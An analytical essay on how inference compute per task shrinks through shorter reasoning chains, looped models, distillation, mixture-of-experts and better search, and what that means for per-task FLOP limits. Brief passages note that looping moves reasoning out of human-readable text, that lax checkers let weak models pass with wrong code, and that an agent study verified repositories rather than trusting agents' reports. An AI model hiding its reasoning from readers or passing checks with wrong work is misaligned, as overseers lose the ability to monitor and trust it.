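Early stopping needs no training. The s1 method cuts the chain off at a fixed number of tokens and makes the model answer. The cut often falls in the middle of a step. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1.

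A gentler rule stops once the answer is stable. Suppose a full chain would take 10,000 tokens. Every 1,000 tokens the system asks for a trial answer, at a cost of 20 tokens, and it stops when three trial answers in a row agree. If the right answer first appears at 4,000 tokens, the chain ends at 6,000, and the six trials add only 120. The risk is that the model may settle on a wrong answer that it would have corrected at 8,000 tokens. Requiring more agreement reduces that risk but also reduces the saving. (A similar rule can end a batch of separate attempts once enough of them agree.)

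All these methods work better if hard problems get more tokens than easy ones. In one training method covered by the survey of reward models, the model attempts each problem several times, and the length penalty increases with the share of attempts that succeed.

Many released models offer a similar choice through an effort setting. Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that the choice of model determines the price of each output token, while the effort level controls how much work the model does in each turn. In the basic formula, the choice of model sets the compute per token and the effort level influences the number of tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model with a penalty for each token, and that a message to the model specifies how much effort to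 use.

In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at the highest setting. With a fourfold range, the same model can fall above or below a limit depending on its effort setting. Any measurement of required compute therefore has to cover every setting.

### Tokens per task in released models

Newer commercial models often need fewer tokens to get the same result. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on a well-known set of software bugs with 76% fewer output tokens. Opus is more expensive than Sonnet and probably larger, so compute probably fell by less than 76%.

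The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, it used a third as many tokens per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55. But it cost 2.5 times as much per token, and the cost per task rose by about 15%. If compute per token also rose 2.5-fold, Astra used only about 17% fewer FLOP per task than Sol. On the firm's general index, Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and used 27,000 tokens per task to Fable's 78,000. The difference in FLOP is unknown because neither company publishes model sizes.

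Newer models do not always use fewer tokens at a given setting. GPT-6.1 Sol used 10 to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, but scored four points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). At its low and medium settings, no other tested model reached the same score with fewer tokens. A regulator who tracked only average tokens per task would have recorded a loss of efficiency, even though the newer model needed fewer tokens to reach a given score.

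OpenAI said in its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Independent tests are consistent with this. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI made all but one of the models whose scores no other model matched with fewer tokens. The exception was Claude Fable 5.2.

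### Reasoning in internal states

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. If a problem needs more sequential work than one pass allows, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back. A looped model can do some of this work internally by sending the same token through a block of layers several times before it writes anything, refining the list of numbers that represents the token.

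*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes a design in which an input block reads the token, a middle block runs repeatedly, and an output block produces the next token. Each extra loop adds computation but no parameters. Some versions vary the number of loops from token to token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents a model designed to use few loops on easy inputs and more on hard ones.

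Looping changes the usual relationship between tokens and FLOP. *Parcae* (2026) counts a layer's parameters ten times if the layer runs ten times, so the basic formula still works if "active parameters" includes every repeated use of a weight. *LoopMTP* (2026) found that models with three to nine loops used 2.5 to 7 times as many FLOP per token as an ordinary model of the same size. If three loops let a model cut its chain from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, total compute would still rise by about a quarter. The chain would have to shrink below about 4,000 tokens for the looped model to use fewer FLOP.

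In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model that runs half of its 24 layers three times per token. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports 3.4 billion active parameters, but the loops reuse some of them, which brings the total to 5.4 billion parameter uses per token. A regulator who entered the first figure in the basic formula would miss more than a third of the compute. In a research version with an adjustable number of loops, the company found that the written reasoning got shorter as loops increased, though it stayed readable. Without any written reasoning, the model could do tasks that take a person about 16 seconds with one pass, and tasks that take about 37 seconds with three.

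A model can also write more tokens while using less compute. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model with the same index score. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 152,000 tokens per task against 110,000, 38% more, yet the firm estimates that it used 2.8 times less compute. Both models have about 27 billion parameters in total, but Qwen3.8 27B uses all of them for each token, while Inkling 2 Mini uses 5.4 billion, counting repeated uses. Multiplying output tokens by active parameters would give a factor of 3.6, so the firm's estimate presumably includes something else, such as input tokens.

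Thinking Machines also notes that looping moves reasoning out of text that people can read. A regulatory limit set in tokens would give developers a reason to do this.

### How far chains can shrink

Theorists have proved that models need a reasoning chain to solve some problems. For example, a standard model that answers immediately can't reliably tell whether two points in a network are connected. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that extra steps help little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but give the model a clear new ability if their number grows in proportion to that length.

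The words in the chain also have to carry information. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that replacing the chain with filler tokens or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to the level possible without a chain. In the paper's experiments, small models answered perfectly with a chain and did no better than chance when it was erased.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the length of the chain for three problems, assuming that only a limited amount of information can flow through a model while it produces one token. One problem is deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros. If the chain is too short, there are two lists with different answers that the model cannot tell apart at any step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. The minimum number of tokens therefore grows at least in proportion to the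 length of the list. The same holds for finding a matching triplet of numbers and for tracing a route through a network. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) derives similar bounds for problems such as multiplication and finding a median, using a different simplified model.

Some problems are exceptions to the rule. A model following a series of pointers, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, needs only as many tokens as there are jumps, however long the list is.

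Tomlinson and colleagues tested the three problems on inputs of 5 to 101 items. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew when reasoning was off, but it was almost perfect with reasoning on, and the token count then grew roughly linearly with input size. Reasoning limits of 50 or 100 words were too tight for the longer inputs. A limit of 200 words was enough for near-perfect accuracy on triplets and routes with 101 items, though the model's own hidden reasoning was much longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on lists of 101 items, or about 80 to 90 per item.

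The bounds therefore leave a lot of room to shorten chains, but not indefinitely. If the true minimum for such a task is one token per item, a model that now uses 85 per item could cut its chain 85-fold. If chains shrank threefold each year, they would reach the minimum after about four years. After that, required compute could fall only through the other factors, such as smaller models. Nobody knows the minimum for most practical tasks, and the proofs establish how it grows with the input but not its value in a particular case.

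The proofs also assume that the model does all the work in its own text. An agent with access to a computer can write a three-line program that counts the ones in a list of any length. An ordinary processor then does the step-by-step work in a negligible number of operations, which fall outside the definition of inference.

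## Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Shortening a reasoning chain leaves the compute per token unchanged. Developers can reduce that too by getting the same answers from a model with fewer active parameters. One way to do this is distillation, in which a student model, usually the smaller of the two, learns from the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model.

### Copying a larger model's solutions

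DeepSeek documented the method in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each of a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and code. It checked the answers with fixed rules where possible and with another model otherwise, then discarded solutions that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 solutions remained, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

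DeepSeek then trained six existing open models on these texts, including the reasoning. At each position the student predicts the next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher produced. Each student went through the examples, about 4.3 billion tokens in total, two or three times. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a student with 32 billion parameters took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the pre-training of R1, more than a thousand times as much.

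| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student based on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
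| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without long reasoning, which scored 9.3% on AIME. But the reduction in compute was smaller than the parameter counts suggest, because R1 activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student uses only 14% less compute per token than R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student uses nearly twice as much as R1.

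The 7-billion-parameter student uses about a fifth of R1's compute per token but scores much lower. DeepSeek also let it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its AIME score to 83.3%. If its chains of thought were as long as R1's, this took about twelve times as much compute as one attempt by R1, though fewer answers per problem might have been enough for a similar score. On these figures, distillation had lowered the compute needed for a 55% success rate on AIME, but not clearly for an 80% rate.

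That changed in May 2025, when DeepSeek released a student with 8 billion parameters, distilled from an updated R1. It scored 86% on the same competition, according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, beating the original R1 with less than a quarter of the compute per token. Its reasoning chains may have been longer, which would reduce the saving per task. The problems had also been public for over a year, so 86% may overstate its ability on new ones.

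### Distillation against reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts in total. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled student. It also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%).

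A student model can learn from far fewer examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a base model trained on only 920 examples, R1's answers to the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, could outperform the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the reinforcement learning and related training behind R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero, and another 5,000 on creating training data. The student benefits from this training without repeating it. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A new capability therefore tends to appear first in a system that takes a lot of compute to build, and distillation then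 makes it available in models that need little compute to run.

### Letting the student write

A student that only copies never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution itself. The teacher then reads it and assigns a probability to each token, which gives a score:

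score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student chose a token it had given a 50% probability. If the teacher gives that token 80%, the score is +0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes it less likely.

Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small model treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a larger model, gave its worst scores to the tokens that began each misleading line of thought. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score. The method also needs little compute, because the small model generates the text and the large one can score all of it in one pass.

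Alibaba used the method for its Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the cost at a tenth of the GPU hours of its full training process for reasoning. Thinking Machines reproduces the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
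| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with OpenThoughts-3, an existing collection of solutions written by another model, and counted the FLOP used. Its student model reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 solutions, and on-policy distillation raised that to 70% using about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on more solutions would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times as much if it also had to generate the solutions. Both estimates are rough because they extrapolate a trend from 400,000 solutions to two million.

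Developers often combine the two methods. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first phase in which small models learn to copy answers from several teachers, and a second in which they generate their own. By 2026 many developers were also using distillation without making the model smaller. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into one model of the same size. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Distilling into a model of the same size doesn't lower the compute per token, but it can raise the success rate, so that a task takes fewer attempts. The coding company Cursor uses a model as its own teacher. One copy has a hint in its prompt, and Cursor trains the other to behave the same way without the hint, which saves those input tokens every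 time the model runs.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) measured how much compute it takes to pass on a skill between models of equal size. The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems, which took an estimated 1,243 GPU hours. The student was the same model before that training. Distillation took about 57 GPU hours and raised the student's average score from 7.1 to 13.6 out of 100, compared with 14.7 for the teacher. The students typically used 51,000 to 54,000 reasoning tokens per problem, while the teacher used 62,000.

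### More text for a smaller model

A developer can also make a small model better by training it on more text. The rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Ord sets out the total in an appendix to the earlier of his two papers. With the usual constants added, it is:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + post-training + 2 × parameters × tokens per use × number of uses

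The number of parameters affects the compute needed for both training and use, but the number of training tokens affects only training compute. If a developer uses ten times as much training compute and follows the rule of thumb, the model grows about 3.2-fold, as does its compute per generated token. If the developer uses the whole increase to train on more text instead, the model improves less, but its compute per token stays the same.

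Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on about 35 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 4,400 tokens per parameter, or 220 times the rule of thumb of about 20. The same compute, about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, could have trained a model 15 times larger on a fifteenth of the text, but generating each token with that model would take 15 times as much compute. *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that the Qwen3 base models, the versions before post-training, match base models of the previous generation about twice their size. The 8-billion model is comparable to the earlier 14-billion one, and the 32-billion model to the earlier 72-billion one. Better data and training methods contributed to this improvement, so the extra text does not account for all of it.

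The practice is becoming more common. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the sizes of published models with the sizes the rule of thumb would give them. The ratio of actual size to rule-of-thumb size falls by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

### Activating part of a model

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers consist of separate blocks, called experts. A small router chooses only a few of them for each token, so the model can store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token.

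Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Its base version scores about the same as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was trained on the same text and uses all its parameters for each token. It scores slightly higher on GPQA (43.9% against 39.9%) and slightly lower on a set of competition mathematics problems (59.0% against 62.0%). A 10,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, compared with 2.8 × 10^14 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Partial activation therefore brings tasks under a FLOP limit, but it doesn't let them run on smaller machines, because the hardware still has to hold all 30 billion parameters in memory, about twice as many as for the other model.

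### The exchange rate between training and inference

Since training and inference can partly replace each other, one can ask how much of one buys how much of the other. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected estimates in 2023, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces. Converted from orders of magnitude into factors, the largest trades they found are:

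| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | 10× | 10× |
| Search in board games | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated attempts with an expensive checker | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated attempts with a cheap checker | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

In every row, one quantity rises while the other falls. As Ruiloba Portilla summarises their rule of thumb, saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

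Ruiloba Portilla checked this against recent models on GPQA Diamond. The best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, so the difference is 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is still between one and two.

A more serious problem is that the comparison counts tokens rather than FLOP, and the models differ in size. If the developers followed the rule of thumb, the models with ten times the training compute are about 3.2 times larger. The smaller models then write 14 times as many tokens but use less than a third of the compute on each, so they use about 4.5 times as many FLOP. If all the models have the same number of active parameters, the factor is 14 for FLOP too.

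These figures, read in reverse, suggest that ten times more training compute would lower per-task compute by a factor of 4.5 to 14. A task that took 10^17 FLOP would then take between 7 × 10^15 and 2.2 × 10^16. The comparison uses the ten best models in each group, whatever their age or maker, so some of the gap may reflect better methods rather than more compute. Extra training may also save less inference compute than these figures suggest. In the first row of the table, a developer uses 16 times as much training compute to reduce inference compute by a factor of five.

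That trade needs about 80 times as much text. For a model that would normally take 10^24 FLOP to train, that is about 145 trillion tokens, four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says such trades often work only within a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

### Compute that a per-task limit does not count

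Training happens once, while inference compute recurs with every use. The number of uses therefore decides whether extra training is worthwhile:

tasks needed to break even = extra training compute ÷ compute saved per task

A distillation run that uses 10^22 FLOP and saves 10^15 FLOP per task will have saved as much compute as it used after ten million tasks. A large provider can reach that number quickly. Epoch AI cites an early claim by Sam Altman that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is ten million tasks at 10,000 tokens each.

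The figure of 10^22 is also somewhat high. Training Thinking Machines' student took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP in total, including the teacher's work but not the pre-training of either model. If an 8-billion-parameter model replaces a 32-billion-parameter one on tasks that both can do with 10,000 tokens, it saves about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per task, so the savings match the training compute after roughly three million tasks.

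Developers have a reason to make such trades even without a law. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that spends 10^21 FLOP on training and 10^23 on inference. If using ten times as much compute for training cut the compute needed per task to a tenth, the company's total would fall from 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP to 2 × 10^22, with no change for users. A per-task limit would add a second reason. A company with only a million tasks would save just 10^21 FLOP on inference, less than the 10^22 FLOP training run would use, but it might do the run anyway to avoid the duties attached to heavier tasks.

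A regulator who looks only at each task would see the saving but not the training run. Adding a share of the training compute to each task does not solve this, because the share shrinks as the number of tasks grows. After ten million tasks it is 10^15 FLOP, equal to the saving, but after a billion it is only 10^13. Training thresholds do little better, since the 10^22 FLOP training run is a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Ruiloba Portilla describes a stricter proposal by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban post-training above 10^23. A run of exactly 10^22 FLOP would be at the first limit and a tenth of the second.

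Creating the training data does require inference, but only a little for each example. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and took about 4 × 10^14 FLOP each to generate. All 800,000 would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, plus the compute for rejected attempts. Whether this exceeds a limit of 10^17 FLOP per task depends on whether the law counts each solution or the whole dataset as a task.

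### Turning costly reasoning into training data

Ord describes a loop in which a model learns from itself instead of from a better model. The developer gives the model a great deal of extra inference compute to improve its results, then trains a new model to produce those results without the extra compute. The developer then gives the new model extra compute, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to look ahead. This combination played better than the network alone. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, and training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the search better in the next round. Progress stopped after 40 days and 29 million games, or about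 1,160 rounds by Ord's reckoning.

With search, the final program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search, it was still rated 3,055, because training had enabled the network to play at a professional level while running only once per move. But much of the program's strength still came from search. By the standard formula for such ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

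For language models, the loop would turn long reasoning into short answers, or many attempts into few. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 16 attempts, and training on the successful attempts raises that to 1 in 4. With a reliable checker, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success falls from 47 to 11. Shortening the reasoning is harder than reducing the number of attempts, because some problems provably require a minimum chain length.

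Ord doubts that the loop will work as well for language models as it did for Go. It may stall quickly, need a larger model in each round, or succeed only where a checker can confirm the answers, as in mathematics and programming. He observed in October 2025 that no lab had visibly made it work.

Developers do use parts of the loop, however. DeepSeek trained R1 itself on the same 800,000 examples, including the 600,000 reasoning solutions from its intermediate version, and Alibaba had its Qwen2.5 models write trillions of tokens of training text for Qwen3. Both new models still reason at length, so neither case is the full loop. Ruiloba Portilla considers the later evidence circumstantial: models are smaller and cheaper to run, which makes such data cheaper to produce, but outsiders can't see whether developers repeat the cycle.

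### Where smaller models fall short

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. Ma also tried two teachers that scored 30 and 35 on the programming problems, more than twice the score of the teacher that worked. With either one, the student's score fell from 7.1 to below 4, and its reasoning during training shrank from around 60,000 tokens to about 1,500. The successful teacher had given higher probabilities to what the student wrote at the start, so its corrections were probably easier to follow. In mathematics, the score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 47.4% to 55.2% when a later version of itself was the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher.

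The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long chains. A small model may therefore need a specially trained teacher, which adds to the cost. But a failed distillation doesn't always keep the required compute high. One of Ma's stronger teachers activates only about 6 billion parameters per token, fewer than its 9-billion-parameter student, so anyone who wanted the better results could have run the teacher instead.

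Small models also gain less from extra tokens on some hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and has more than five times as many total parameters, but it activates only 1.4 times as many for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's, or about 3.6 times as much per FLOP. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

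The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, though ranking the tests by advantage did not exactly match ranking them by difficulty. Each slope was estimated from just three effort settings, so the ratios are imprecise. If the pattern holds, small models will be able to do routine tasks within a fixed compute limit well before they can do the hardest ones.

There may also be a size below which more training doesn't help. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that very small models fail to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. A developer who needs only one rare task can partly avoid this by training a small model mostly on that task, if a capable teacher model can write the examples.

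## Better search and fewer attempts

The last factor in the basic formula is the number of attempts. A model picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on its fifth try after failing four times. Search means generating several candidates and choosing among them. Developers reduce the compute that search needs by raising the chance that each candidate is right, or by abandoning wrong ones sooner.

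### What each method generates and discards

| Method | Generated | Scored | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Complete attempts, until one passes | Each attempt, as right or wrong | Every attempt before the first success |
| Majority voting | Complete attempts | Nothing; the system counts matching final answers | All but the most common answer |
| Selection by a checker | A fixed number of complete attempts | Each attempt, with a number | All but the highest-scoring attempt |
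| Tree search | Several partial solutions, one step at a time | Each partial solution | The weaker ones, before the model finishes them |

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared selection and tree search on competition mathematics. In beam search, one of the tree searches it tested, a model might write 16 possible first steps. A checker scores them, and the model writes four continuations of each of the best four, which makes 16 again. Another version looks a few steps ahead before scoring, and with three steps of lookahead it takes four times as much compute.

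Beam search beat selection when the compute budget was small but often fell behind when it was large. With a large budget, it began to find text that the checker scored too highly, such as repetitive steps or solutions only one or two steps long. Lookahead generally did worst for the same compute.

The best method depended on the question's difficulty, so Snell and colleagues chose a method for each difficulty level. With 16 attempts, this roughly matched the accuracy of 64 ordinary attempts. When the model could also revise its own answers, 64 attempts roughly matched 256 ordinary ones. These counts exclude the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. On the hardest questions, no search method made much progress.

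### How many attempts a task needs

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent and the checker never errs. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for 95% | Average number used if the system stops at the first success |
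|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95 |
| 10% | 29 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.9 |

A compute limit lowers the chance of completing a task but doesn't make success impossible. If each attempt takes 10^15 FLOP, a limit of 10^17 FLOP allows 100 attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, while a 95% chance would take about 300.

Raising a model's chance of success per attempt saves more attempts than improving the search over poor guesses. Going from a 1% chance to 10% cuts the number of attempts about tenfold. At 1%, the fourfold saving from better search that Snell and colleagues found would cut 299 attempts to 75, about as many as a model with a 4% chance needs without better search. Once the chance reaches 50%, search can cut the number of attempts by at most a factor of five, because the system has to make at least one.

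An attempt that is more likely to succeed can also take more compute. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, at equal total FLOP. On three of four sets of problems, the smaller model solved more problems with many attempts than the larger model did with a few. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

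Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. The smaller Llama model solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time, so ten independent attempts would give a 96% chance of success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues needed 100 attempts per problem to solve 83% of them at least once, and 10,000 to solve 98%. Switching to another model may not help much, since Google's Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems.

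### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on success. Let f be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and suppose that it accepts every right one. If the system submits the first answer that passes, Iyengar's formula becomes:

success after n attempts = (p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, right or wrong. As n grows, success approaches p ÷ s and stops there:

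| Chance of success per attempt | Ceiling if the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Ceiling if it accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

With the worse checker, a model that succeeds half the time can still barely reach 95%, but it needs nine attempts instead of five. The two weaker models can't reach 95% with any amount of compute, because their maximum accuracy is limited by how often their first guess is right, and more attempts don't raise it.

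Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in real code. They let models try programming exercises until a solution passed the standard tests, then ran much more thorough hidden tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed only the standard tests. Some of these models were so unreliable that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. If a wrong program does some harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten even when compute is free, because false passes are most common on the problems that need many attempts.

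Adding checkers doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, a majority vote among judges can make accepted answers less reliable, though it did not on GPQA's science questions.

### Spending attempts where they help

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows why giving easy problems fewer attempts and hard ones more can fail to save attempts. If k attempts are already planned for a problem and each succeeds with probability p, the value of planning one more is p(1 − p)^k, the chance that the first k fail and the next succeeds. With ten attempts planned for each problem, the value of an eleventh is 0.05% when p = 50%, 3.5% when p = 10% and 0.9% when p = 1%, so it should go to the problem of middling difficulty.

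Bae tested published rules that give harder problems more attempts, using each problem's true success rate. When the model could solve most of the problems, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over giving every problem the same number of attempts. When the model failed at most of them, the best rule achieved 13% or less, because it used attempts on problems the model had almost no chance of solving.

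A system needs information to tell hard problems from ones it cannot solve. Bae used a reliable checker and records of how a related model had done on the same problems to decide which unsolved problem to try next. On the hardest set, a small model then solved 27% of the problems instead of 14%, with the same average of 16 attempts each. Without such records, no strategy beat taking the unsolved problems in turn. A company that reruns the same tests on every new model has these records, but they don't exist for a new task. The gain also almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) similarly reports that adaptive methods gained less on the hardest level of MATH-500, where the checker's scores were less reliable.

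A system can also drop weak attempts before the model finishes them. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model often can't recover from an early error, so finishing the attempt wastes compute and adds a wrong vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's own probabilities to spot weak attempts. Their system lets the model complete 16 attempts and records its confidence in each stretch of 2,048 tokens. It then cuts off any later attempt whose confidence falls below a threshold based on those 16. It stops altogether when one answer holds 95% of the votes, weighted by confidence, or after 512 attempts.

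Stopping a vote early saves compute even without such a signal. If nine models vote and the first five agree, the other four can't change the result. *EMS* (2026) applies this idea to groups of models. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reuses partial results. The model writes one solution, and the system starts new attempts from points where that solution might have gone another way. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) explores such branches in a fixed order so that it never writes the same one twice. That helps most with small budgets and tightly constrained problems, where random attempts often repeat each other.

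| Method | Compared with | Fewer tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, cautious setting | Vote of 512 attempts | 19–59% | −0.9 to +1.6 points |
| Fu and colleagues, aggressive setting | Vote of 512 attempts | 44–85% | −0.9 to +7.8 points |
| *EMS* | Full vote among models | 44% | None on average |
| *Fork-Think with Confidence* | Vote of separate attempts | 7–30% | Comparable |

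Most of these savings are less than a factor of three, but that can be enough to bring a task under a fixed limit. An 8-billion-parameter model using a vote over 512 attempts on AIME 2025 generated about 13 million tokens per problem, or 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP by the basic formula. The aggressive setting cut this to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP and raised accuracy from 82.3% to 86.4%. However, the baseline was wasteful, because a single attempt already scored 76.9% and a much smaller vote might have come close to 82%. The required compute therefore probably fell by less than the table suggests.

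### How the design of an agent changes its compute

For an agent, one attempt is a series of model calls. The harness is the software that sends requests to the model, carries out the actions the model outputs, and sets how much text goes into each call.

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested seven harnesses and five models on the same task. The agent had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers inspected the repository after every run instead of relying on the agent's report. The table gives medians for completed runs.

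| Harness | Runs completed | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 | 824 |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 | 1,064 |
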